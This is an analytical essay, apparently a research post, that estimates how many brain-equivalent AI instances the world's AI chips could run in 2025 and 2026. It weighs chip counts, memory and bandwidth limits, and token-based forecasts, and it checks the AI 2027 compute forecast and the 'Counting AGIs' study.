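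Chips that Nvidia has sold may still be in a warehouse or a half-built data centre. The chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September (about 16 million H100-equivalents) if installation takes three months, or by the end of June (about 12 million) if it takes six. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The higher figure therefore looks more likely, although Nvidia sometimes records a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware.

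The best evidence for 2026 is Li's finding, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the total 8-bit capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 12.6 million H100-equivalents for mid-2025, which implies about 33 million for mid-2026. Starting from the rounder figure of 12 million gives 31 million. On the same assumptions about installation, between 20 and 27 million H100-equivalents were running.

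Google shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. If sales of all chips were 2.5 times those of a year earlier, the world total passed 40 million H100-equivalents around the end of September.

Epoch AI does not subtract broken or retired chips, but this makes little difference because most of the chips are recent. The chips in its data from 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and removing all of them would lower the mid-2026 total by only 5%.

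### How fast it is growing

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October it estimated growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubling every nine months.

Both rates measure growth in the capacity sold each quarter, and they differ mostly because of 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just set off a rush to buy H100s, and quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold that year. A trend line that includes 2023 is therefore steeper than one fitted only to the calmer years after it. An older Epoch AI estimate for Nvidia chips alone, 2.3-fold growth a year since 2019, also suggests that 2023 was unusual.

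When sales growth slows after a sudden jump, the compute stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because the chips already in use are few compared with the new ones. Epoch AI's quarterly figures show this pattern, with the stock growing about 3.5-fold in the year to mid-2025 and 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If sales go on growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at that rate too.

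There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find it statistically significant. The slowdown may only be a lull between products, because Nvidia had not booked any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of July 2026.

Money is a more serious limit on growth. The largest buyers have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar has bought about 30% more computing power each year, so the computing power they buy has grown about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output, and sees no guarantee of rapid growth after that. A slowdown would affect how much spare hardware was available if an algorithm as efficient as the brain were found late.

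### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. Of the capacity sold since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, while Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI laboratories and the rest of the business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the five best-resourced developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025.

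| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI calculated how many chips that would run. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave nearly the same number, 1.64 million chips. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can only guess how the parent companies divide up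 their chips.

The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's capacity if 16 million H100-equivalents were running, or 51% if only 12 million were. In May 2026, before these estimates, Epoch AI concluded from rougher numbers that the five developers probably had access to less than half of the world's capacity. That conclusion is likely correct, but it depends on how long installation takes.

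Much of the remaining capacity is used for work that has little to do with chatbots. Instagram uses large numbers of accelerators to choose posts and advertisements, and about half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics use some of the rest.

The leading developers may not leave that much capacity unused for long. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's capacity, and their capacity quadrupled every year while the world's tripled. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Whoever then discovered an algorithm as efficient as the brain would have far fewer chips to rent from anybody else.

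### What consumer graphics cards would add

Epoch AI leaves out gaming cards. If, as a rough guess, 200 million of them are in working order and average 10^13 FLOP/s, a hundredth of an H100, together they would have 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 6% of the mid-2026 stock. The total would be 0.5 million with 100 million cards at half that speed, and 6 million with 300 million cards at twice that speed.

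Nvidia's accounts suggest that even the high figure is probably too high. In its fiscal year to January 2025, data-centre sales were $115.3 billion, more than 80% of the company's revenue, so everything else, including gaming cards, brought in less than $29 billion. If a FLOP/s costs the same in a gaming card as in a $25,000 H100, that sum would buy at most 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The true number could be higher, because gaming cards may cost less per FLOP/s and other companies sell them too, but consumer cards are unlikely to come anywhere near the capacity of the data centres.

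They are also scattered across millions of homes, so it would be hard to use them all for one task. They matter most if Byrnes is right that a single good card can run a whole mind.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

A chip's peak rating is its speed when all its arithmetic circuits are busy on every clock cycle. Real programs run slower because the circuits often wait for data from memory or another chip. In his forecast of AI computing power for the scenario *AI 2027*, Romeo Dean assumes that AI training achieves 40% of the peak.

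Chips' performance at inference can differ even more from their rated peak speeds. Epoch AI has an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model is working as an agent, with about 262,000 tokens (chunks of text) of earlier material held in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process for each request. Memory size, memory speed and the links between chips all affect the result. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article in the Russian trade press, gives details of the index. A GB300, a late version of Blackwell, scores eight times as high on it as an H200, the H100's successor, though its 8-bit peak is only about two and a half times as high. In mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak capacity and 73% of its capacity for this kind of inference.

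The index is calculated from specifications. When Epoch AI ran the model Kimi K3 on a GB300, it got about half the predicted throughput.

Peak FLOP/s overstates what the chips can do, but its growth understates how quickly they are improving at running today's models. Inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year that peak capacity grew 2.6-fold. A brain-like algorithm might gain more or less from these improvements than today's models do, depending on how much data it moves.

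About 20 to 27 million H100-equivalents were probably running in mid-2026. If they achieved the 40% of peak performance that Dean gives, they would provide roughly as much computation as 8 to 11 million H100s running at peak, or about 10^22 FLOP/s. An algorithm that spends most of its time fetching data could achieve much less.

### The AI 2027 forecast

The chip forecast in *AI 2027*, which describes very rapid progress in AI, is one of the few parts that anyone can already check. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) projected that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. He expected that each year chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would make 1.65 times as much chip area, which together give growth of about 2.2-fold. He thought production would be limited by advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and by the supply of memory.

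His unit differs slightly from Epoch AI's. He multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, which usually gives the same ratio between chips, and he leaves out any chip with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance. In Epoch AI's data, those weaker chips make up about 0.8 million of the 6.9 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2024, so the two series are close enough to compare.

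| End of year | Dean's forecast (April 2025) | Epoch AI's sales data, with projections from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million if sales grow 2.5-fold |
| 2027 | 100 million | about 86 million if sales then stay flat, 135 million if they grow 2.5-fold again |

Dean overestimated the initial number of chips and underestimated how fast it would grow, and by the end of 2025 the two errors had roughly cancelled out. Sales have since outpaced his forecast. He expected chip makers to produce 25 million H100-equivalents in all of 2026, and they sold about 12 million in the first half, with sales still rising.

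For total sales to reach 100 million by the end of 2027, chip makers would have to sell about 47 million that year, roughly 1.4 times their likely total for 2026. That would be much slower growth than in any recent year. At the recent pace, total sales would reach 100 million in about the third quarter of 2027, though it would take a few more months for that many chips to be installed and running.

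*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, a press article by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues from August 2026, gave a lower projection. Citing Epoch AI, it put the number of AI chips in the world's data centres at about 20 million, doubling every nine months and reaching about 200 million by the end of 2028. At that rate, the world would have only about 70 million at the end of 2027. But if the 20 million refers to H100-equivalents, it is the total for the end of 2025, and the projection starts from a figure about eight months out of date.

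The data therefore favour Dean's number, and the main thing that could still make it wrong is a sharp cut in spending during 2027. He expected growth to be harder after that, because AI chips would by then use so much of the most advanced factories' output that the supply of silicon wafers would start to limit production.

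## Why memory may limit the count more than arithmetic

Dividing the compute stock by a brain's FLOP/s counts only arithmetic, but each instance also needs memory to store its knowledge. At the end of 2025, the chips in operation were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. That many H100s have enough memory for about 13,000 instances at 100 terabytes each, or 130 million at 10 gigabytes each. This ten-thousandfold gap is as wide as Carlsmith's whole range for the brain's computation.

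### Fetching data

A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it to each arriving spike, so the brain stores and computes in the same place. A chip's cores do the arithmetic, but most of the numbers they need sit in high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as memory stacks placed next to the cores to feed them data. Chip designers could put more memory among the cores, but *Scaling the Memory Wall*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that this kind of memory holds little for its size, though it is extremely fast. Ordinary computer memory is cheap and dense but slow, and high-bandwidth memory is a compromise between the two.

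An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes a second from it, according to Nvidia (2024). It does about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 10^15 on 16-bit numbers. The advertised rates are twice as high because they apply only to sparse data, where the chip can skip multiplications by zero.

The chip can do about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A program that uses each number it fetches only once leaves the arithmetic circuits idle more than 99% of the time. A brain works roughly like such a program, since each spike through a synapse uses that synapse's strength once.

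### What brain simulations run into

Simulations that model each neuron run into the limits of memory before those of arithmetic. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, in which memory size largely determined how many neurons each GPU could handle. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 to 119 seconds, depending on how often the neurons fired. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that in a simulation of the same size, the GPUs ran far below their peak speed because the data for sparse spikes are scattered around memory and cannot be fetched in long runs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that memory capacity and the links between chips, not processing power, are now the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's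 brain.

The memory needed depends on how much the program records about each synapse. The widely used simulator NEST uses 64 bits for each synapse's strength and 24 for its delay, or 11 bytes, according to *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight resolution* (2021). At that rate, 10^14 synapses would fill about 14,000 H100s. According to the same paper, networks keep their main features when the strengths are stored much more coarsely, so one byte per synapse is a reasonable allowance. The synapses would then take up 100 terabytes, which fills 1,250 H100s, while a single H100 could do the arithmetic for a brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s.

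*Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* also estimates about 100 terabytes. It assumes 5 to 10 raw bits per synapse and divides by ten for redundancy, leaving about one bit for each of 10^15 synapses. With 10^14 synapses, which the evidence supports better, the same method gives about 12 terabytes, or the memory of 156 H100s.

### Byrnes's much smaller estimate

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that a person's cortex stores about 10 gigabytes of information, and he thinks counting synapses is the wrong way to measure what a person knows. He starts from GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters he guesses would compress to about 100 gigabytes. He also guesses that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much information about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects as any person does. That leaves about one gigabyte for the tenth of the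 cortex that stores such things, and so 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. As a check, he calculates that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes, and he thinks that rate is, if anything, too high.

On this estimate, each synapse would hold a thousandth of a bit on average. Byrnes offers some reasons why the brain might store so little per synapse. The visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches, each covering a different part of the scene, and each probably has to learn separately to detect edges. A program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Because the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, he adds a more general reason. Synapses calculate as well as store information, so if 1,000 different calculations use the same fact, the brain may need 1,000 synapses to hold it.

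Readers raised the case of Kim Peek, who reportedly knew 9,000 books nearly word for word. At a megabyte each, the books would take up 9 gigabytes, almost all of Byrnes's limit, leaving little for abilities such as walking and recognising faces. Byrnes estimated that the books would take closer to 3 gigabytes after compression, but conceded that the total might be much higher because Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes.

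The change somewhat weakens his claim that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI, though he says it makes little difference to his conclusions. The RTX 4090 in his example has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes would not fit, and the card could read that much only ten times a second, compared with 100 times for the original estimate. His best defence is that people don't search everything they know each time they have a thought. A friend may have to mention a drawing from school before you notice that a painting looks like it, which suggests that most memories go unused until something prompts them. A PC could keep the information it isn't using in its slower main memory.

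### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who has worked on GPU programming and studied neuroscience, thinks that training such an AI would take about 1,000 GPUs, more because of memory than arithmetic. He accepts that the brain's true information content is probably much smaller than 10^14 bytes, but argues that a circuit cannot be both efficient to run and compact, so compressing the brain's knowledge would require extra computation.

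His example comes from computer graphics. A small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in little space, but computing a single point requires all of its parameters. Storing the scene as a tree or lookup table takes far more space, but a program can then find each point in a few steps. Another example came up when Byrnes mentioned a mathematical theory of infinitely wide neural networks, which people can use without infinite memory. A commenter pointed out that the training time then grows with the square of the number of examples, which makes the method impractical for large datasets.

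Byrnes replied that if the brain used its vast number of synapses to save computation, it should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. He estimates that it gets a tenth as much, and Cannell estimates that the two are about equal. Both estimates weaken the idea that the extra synapses save computation. Cannell answered that they instead let the brain learn from little data. By his estimates, GPT-3 saw from 50 to nearly 1,000 times as much text as a person does.

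Today's language models give Byrnes some support. Kimi K2.5, which Nvidia uses to illustrate the performance of its newest chips, has a trillion parameters. At 8 bits each they take up a terabyte, a hundredth of Cannell's figure, yet models of that size know far more facts than any person. They learned those facts by reading an enormous amount, which an AI company has to arrange only once for all its copies. But an instance that has to learn a new job from a few weeks of experience cannot make up for a small memory that way. Byrnes accepts part of this. He now distinguishes the useful information in a brain from its capacity, and he thinks learners may need spare capacity to track many unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be true. He guesses that this matters for fewer than 1% of the spikes through synapses, and that a program could look up everything else in a much smaller compressed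 store, though nobody has built such a system.

### The memory-limited count

Sixteen million H100s have a total of 1.28 × 10^18 bytes of memory. If every instance has its own complete copy of its stored knowledge, the number of instances that fit is that total divided by the size of one copy.

| Memory per instance | Basis | Instances on 16 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 bytes (100 terabytes) | One byte per synapse | 13,000 |
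| 10^12 bytes (1 terabyte) | A trillion-parameter language model | 1.3 million |
| 10^11 bytes (100 gigabytes) | Byrnes's corrected limit | 13 million |
| 10^10 bytes (10 gigabytes) | Byrnes's original limit | 130 million |

The chips also have to do the arithmetic, so the real count is the smaller of this number and the number their FLOP/s allow. For a brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s, memory becomes the tighter limit once an instance needs more than 80 gigabytes. Byrnes's corrected figure is above that threshold.

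Estimating memory from H100-equivalents adds some error, because Epoch AI's unit doesn't include memory. The error seems small for bandwidth. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 could together read 70 million terabytes a second from memory. That is the bandwidth of 21 million H100s, close to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

### When instances share one memory

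Companies that run language models usually have one copy answer many users at once, which is called batching. Suppose a model's parameters, or weights, take up 40 gigabytes of an H100's memory, and the model uses every weight once for each token it produces. The chip takes 12 milliseconds to read the weights and only 0.04 milliseconds to do the multiplications and additions. If it answers 100 users together, it still reads each weight once but uses it 100 times. The reading still takes 12 milliseconds, the arithmetic takes 4, and the chip produces 100 tokens instead of one. At about 300 users, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. The practical limit is usually lower, because the chip must also store and read each user's conversation.

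Copies of a brain-like algorithm could share in the same way as long as they all know the same things. Each would still need private memory for its current thoughts. Byrnes expects this to be small because the neocortex has only about 20 billion neurons, but even one byte per neuron comes to 20 gigabytes, twice his original estimate for everything a person knows. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. If a brain's knowledge takes 100 gigabytes and each instance's private data takes 20, the server can hold five instances with separate copies of the knowledge, or 27 that share one copy. Across 16 million chips, sharing raises the count from 10 million to 54 million.

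Sharing makes far more difference if Cannell is right about the size of the memory. A cluster of 1,500 H100s could hold one shared 100-terabyte copy and have 20 terabytes left, enough for the private data of 1,000 instances. The world's chips would then have room for nearly 11 million instances, compared with 13,000 without sharing.

Bandwidth would bring that number down again. The users in a batch all need the same weights at the same moment, but a brain uses only its few active synapses, and two instances thinking about different things would mostly use different ones. Sharing synapses would save space, but each instance would still have to fetch its own data. Cannell estimates that a model of the whole brain reads about 10^14 bytes a second. Sixteen million H100s can read 5.4 × 10^19 bytes a second, enough for 540,000 instances. If each instance read only 10^13 bytes a second, the low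 end of the range for spikes through synapses, the chips could serve 5.4 million.

Learning is a harder problem, because an instance that changes its weights can no longer share all of them with other instances. Byrnes and Cannell both expect human-level AI to keep learning while it works. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell writes that such an AI's training run "doesn't really end". If every instance rewrote most of its memory, each would need a complete copy, and the counts in the table would apply.

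Instances could also share one copy of the memory and each store only its own changes. If each instance altered 1% of a 100-terabyte memory, it would need a private terabyte, plus a record of which synapses had changed, and the world's chips would have room for at most 1.3 million instances. On Byrnes's figures, a year of nonstop learning at 100 bits a second would add only 0.4 gigabytes to each instance's 20 gigabytes of private data. The number of human-level workers that today's chips can hold therefore depends heavily on how compactly a program can store new learning. Today's systems provide little evidence about this because most of them do not change their weights while they work.

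### What newer chips change

Newer chips have more memory, but Nvidia has lately increased arithmetic speed more than memory. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 and the same arithmetic speed, so it directly eases the memory limit. Rubin, which Nvidia is now putting into production, has 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU and can read 19.2 terabytes a second from it. That is 3.6 times the H100's memory and 5.7 times its bandwidth, but Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic is 8.8 times as fast.

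A Rubin GPU therefore counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents but has only 3.6 times the memory of an H100. A stock of 16 million H100-equivalents made up entirely of Rubin GPUs could hold about 5,200 instances at 100 terabytes each, less than half as many as 16 million actual H100s. The gap is much smaller at 16 bits, where Rubin is only four times as fast as an H100. As Rubin becomes more common, counts based on H100-equivalents will increasingly overstate how many instances the chips can hold when each needs a lot of memory.

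A single large instance does become easier to run on Rubin GPUs. One hundred terabytes would fill about 350 of them, which fit in five of Nvidia's racks, whereas the 1,250 H100s needed to hold the same amount would take up 156 separate servers. Nvidia connects the GPUs within a rack at 3 terabytes a second each, more than three times the speed of the H100's links. Each rack can also have up to 54 terabytes of slower memory, which could hold knowledge that an instance rarely needs.

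Total memory bandwidth has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2022, compared with the 3.3-fold annual growth in arithmetic that Epoch AI estimated over about the same period. Sustaining that growth depends on a few memory manufacturers. High-bandwidth memory became the main bottleneck in making AI chips during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, and AI chips used more than 90% of that year's production. Anyone who found a brain-like algorithm that needed a lot of memory would at first be limited to the memory already attached to the world's chips.

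## How many brain-equivalents the existing chips could run

The AI chips running at the end of 2025 had a combined capacity of about 16 million H100s, or 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, as Carlsmith thinks it probably is, those chips could run about 16 million brain-equivalents. The chips sold by mid-2026 could run twice as many once data centres install them all.

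| Computation per brain (FLOP/s) | Where the figure comes from | Instances on 16 million H100-equivalents (running, end of 2025) | Instances on 32 million H100-equivalents (sold by mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 1.6 billion | 3.2 billion |
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound; Moravec | 160 million | 320 million |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's "probably enough"; Drexler | 16 million | 32 million |
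| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's range | 160,000 | 320,000 |
| 10^20 | Low end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 160 | 320 |

If matching a human brain takes 10^14 FLOP/s, the existing chips could run more than 140 million brain-equivalents. If it takes 10^20 FLOP/s, they could run roughly 150, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves expect software to need less than 10^20.

Each entry is the number if chips ran at their rated 16-bit speed and arithmetic were the only limit. The entries would double at 8 bits, and memory limits would lower some of them.

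### Which inputs matter most

Dean's assumption of 40% of peak speed is for training. Running a model for customers is usually less efficient, because requests arrive at irregular times and are hard to group. Dean assumes 10% for the models OpenAI served in 2024, and Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives a range of 5% to 30%. The 16 million instances possible at peak speed would fall to 6.4 million at 40% and 800,000 at 5%.

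Accounting for working hours raises the estimate if instances are compared with workers. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an instance that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 people, and 16 million instances work as many as 67 million people. Nobody knows whether a brain-like algorithm would need some equivalent of sleep to sort out what it had learned, which would reduce the gain.

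How many brain-equivalents one owner could run also depends on its share of the chips. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were 11% of those running at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it divided them about evenly between research and serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so new instances would mostly have to displace paying work.

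The next table changes one input at a time, starting from 16 million.

| Input | Range | Result | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per brain | 10^17 to 10^13 FLOP/s | 160,000 to 1.6 billion instances | 10,000-fold |
| Share of the chips | OpenAI's alone to all of them | 1.74 to 16 million instances | 9-fold |
| Achieved speed | 5% to 40% of peak | 0.8 to 6.4 million instances | 8-fold |
| Hours worked | 40 to 168 a week | 16 to 67 million full-time workers | 4-fold |
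| Chips in existence | 12 to 32 million H100-equivalents | 12 to 32 million instances | 3-fold |

If the last four inputs all erred in the same direction, they would move the answer about 800-fold. The brain figure alone would move it 10,000-fold across Carlsmith's range, even without counting Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Better data on chip sales would therefore hardly narrow the estimate. If chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold error in the brain figure changes the count as much as two and a half years of growth.

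The AI chips running in mid-2026 could probably sustain about 10^22 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that is enough for 10 million brain-equivalents. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 42 million full-time employees.

### Against the workforce

About 3.5 billion people have jobs, and *Compute as People*, a blog post by caseymilkweed, puts the number of knowledge workers at roughly a billion. So 42 million is a little over 1% of the world's workforce and about 4% of its knowledge workers. Adding that many workers would matter a great deal to some industries, but the world's labour force grows by about that many people every year or so through population growth.

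AI research is a far smaller field. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together have around 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers. Ten million instances would be a thousand per employee.

The 16 million H100s could run 10,000 brain-equivalent instances even if each needed 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is well above the top of Carlsmith's range. To match the hours of 3.5 billion workers, each instance would have to need less than 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to the bottom of the range, even with every chip running at its rated speed all day. The instances could therefore outnumber the world's AI researchers on nearly any estimate of the brain's computing needs except the highest, but could double the world's workforce only on the very lowest. People who argue for a fast takeoff accordingly focus on research, where the instances would be most numerous relative to people.

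### Counting by tokens

Some forecasters estimate human equivalents without comparing chips to the brain. They use tokens, the units of text that language models produce, which average about three-quarters of a word. They divide the number of tokens a set of chips can produce each second by the number of tokens per second they count as equal to one person.

The human rate depends on what one chooses to count. *Counting AGIs* (Stewart Hunter and Taylor, 2024) collects several possible rates. People type about 52 words a minute, or 1.2 tokens a second, and read about 238 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens a second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed 100 tokens a minute for a person's inner monologue, or 1.7 a second. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used 10 words a second, or 13.3 tokens, as a deliberate overestimate of all the writing, thinking and speaking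 one person does. The fastest of these rates is 11 times the slowest, a much smaller spread than in the estimates for the brain. Every token count also assumes that a token from the AI is worth as much as a token's worth of human thought.

Davidson applied his rate to GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. He reckoned that training it took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, so OpenAI must have had machines that could do 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. He inferred about 5 × 10^11 parameters from a rule of thumb that developers get the best model for their money by training on about 20 tokens for each parameter. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, or 10^12 FLOP, so the machines could write 3 million tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second each, that is 300,000 copies of GPT-4. (At 10 words a second it would be 225,000, because he treated words and tokens as the same.)

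Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, three times as much as running the model. So in another 115 days the machines that trained GPT-4 could write three times as much text as the model had learned from. Davidson's count grows with each generation because the amount these machines can write grows with the amount of training text. He assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training text. It would then need a hundred times as much computing power to train but only ten times as much to run, so the machines that trained it could run 3 million copies. For GPT-6 the count would be 30 million. These counts don't measure ability. Three hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 could write as much as 300,000 fast-thinking people, but they couldn't do those people's jobs.

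Aschenbrenner was more aggressive in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that the price of a token from the best model stays roughly flat as models improve. Under the 20-tokens rule, the cost of running a model rises with the square root of its training computation, but he thought that better algorithms accounted for about half of all progress (measured in powers of ten) and would cancel the increase. Every extra chip would then increase the number of copies that could run. He estimated that the chips he expected developers to have when they reached human-level AI could run "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents", soon at ten times human speed or more.

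Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a similar but less detailed estimate in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wrote that the cluster used to train a powerful model, at the size he expected by about 2027, could run millions of instances of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Multiplying copies by speed gives tens or hundreds of millions of human-equivalents. Dean projects that the leading developer will have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, or 15 to 20 million brain-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

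Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was the earliest of the four. He wrote in 2022 that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would require many more chips than exist now. If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, running 300 million copies for a year takes about 10^31 FLOP, and the 16 million H100s would need 19 years at full speed. At 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, they would still need nearly two years.

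### Fewer copies at higher speed

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both multiply the number of copies by their speed, as though one could be freely exchanged for the other. Dean worked through this tradeoff for a thousand hypothetical 2027 inference chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory that it can read at 720 terabytes a second. The model in Dean's example has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each.

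If each chip holds its own copy of the parameters, it has about 11 terabytes left to store conversations, enough for 440 at once. Producing the next token in all of them means reading 16 terabytes, so each conversation advances at 45 tokens a second, and the thousand chips together produce about 20 million tokens a second. To speed up each conversation, Dean spreads one copy of the parameters over ten chips and serves only ten conversations with it. Each conversation then runs 30 times as fast, at 1,350 tokens a second, but the thousand chips serve only 1,000 conversations, so their total output falls by 93%, to 1.35 million tokens a second.

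Counting human-equivalents at the slow setting therefore overstates how many a developer would have if it wanted speed. Dean's forecasts for the leading developer fall between the extremes. He expects it to spend only 6% of its computing capacity on running AI researchers, because it will need the rest for their experiments and for training. His tables show 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of that year, which is 19 million human-equivalents at Davidson's human rate. His summary gives a million copies at 50 times human speed for the same period, which would be 50 million.

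### The five methods in *Counting AGIs*

Stewart Hunter and Taylor wrote their study in four weeks, for a course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. They estimated how many copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could run when developers first build one. They define AGI as a system that can autonomously do virtually anything a human professional can. They assumed that the developer would run the AGI on the machines that had trained it. To estimate the computing speed of those machines, they divided Epoch AI's projection of the largest possible training run for each year by 100 days. They then used several methods to estimate how much computation one AGI needs.

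| Method | Assumption | AGIs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed ratio | Running cost per token rises in step with training computation | 7,800 to 90,000 using GPT-3's ratio, 52,000 to 5.9 million using GPT-4's, in any year |
| 2. Flat cost | A token always costs what it cost with GPT-4 | 6.1 billion in 2030 |
| 3. Brain | 10^15 FLOP/s each | 22 million in 2030 |
| 4. Chips | A developer has 102 million H100-equivalents and a model 100 times GPT-4's size | 20 to 225 million in 2030, or 65 to 750 million if chips make better use of their memory |
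| 5. Capability per token | An AI needs 10 to 100,000 times as many tokens as a person | The other four, divided by that factor |

The first method gives the same answer every year because the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, and the two thought it the least justifiable of the five. The second multiplies ChatGPT's traffic by the growth in training runs. They estimated that traffic at 9 million tokens a second, equal to about 675,000 people at Davidson's rate.

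Most of the arithmetic is correct, with a few small errors. The ratio of GPT-4's training computation to its computation per token is 6 trillion, not the printed 59.7 billion, though the populations calculated from the ratio are correct. The third and fourth methods differ partly because they use different amounts of hardware for the same developer in the same year, about 22 million H100s in one and 102 million in the other.

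The fifth method's formula divides by an AI's capability per token when it should multiply by it. The formula divides the available computation by the computation an AGI needs times its capability per token. If an AI's tokens are only a tenth as useful, it needs ten times as many, so the population should shrink, but dividing by 0.1 makes it ten times larger. The table's figures change in the right direction, so they must have been calculated by multiplying. The table is also presented as using human reading speed throughout, but its flat-cost column uses Davidson's faster rate. At reading speed, the starting figure for 2030 would be about 15 billion, not 6.1 billion.

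They also averaged all the estimates from the first four methods and got 2.8 billion. Without the ten highest and ten lowest, the average was 61 million. Adjusting for round-the-clock work, several developers reaching AGI, and a halt to all training raises these averages to 67 billion and 1.5 billion.

An average summarises these estimates poorly because it depends mostly on the few largest values. Suppose that 10^13, 10^14, 10^15, 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP/s are equally likely values for the computing power needed to match the brain. With the middle value, the chips of 2025 could run 16 million instances, but the average across all five is 356 million, and the most optimistic value, 10^13 FLOP/s, accounts for 90% of that average. The study's verbal conclusion, somewhere between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, is more useful than its averages.

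### One developer's machines or everyone's

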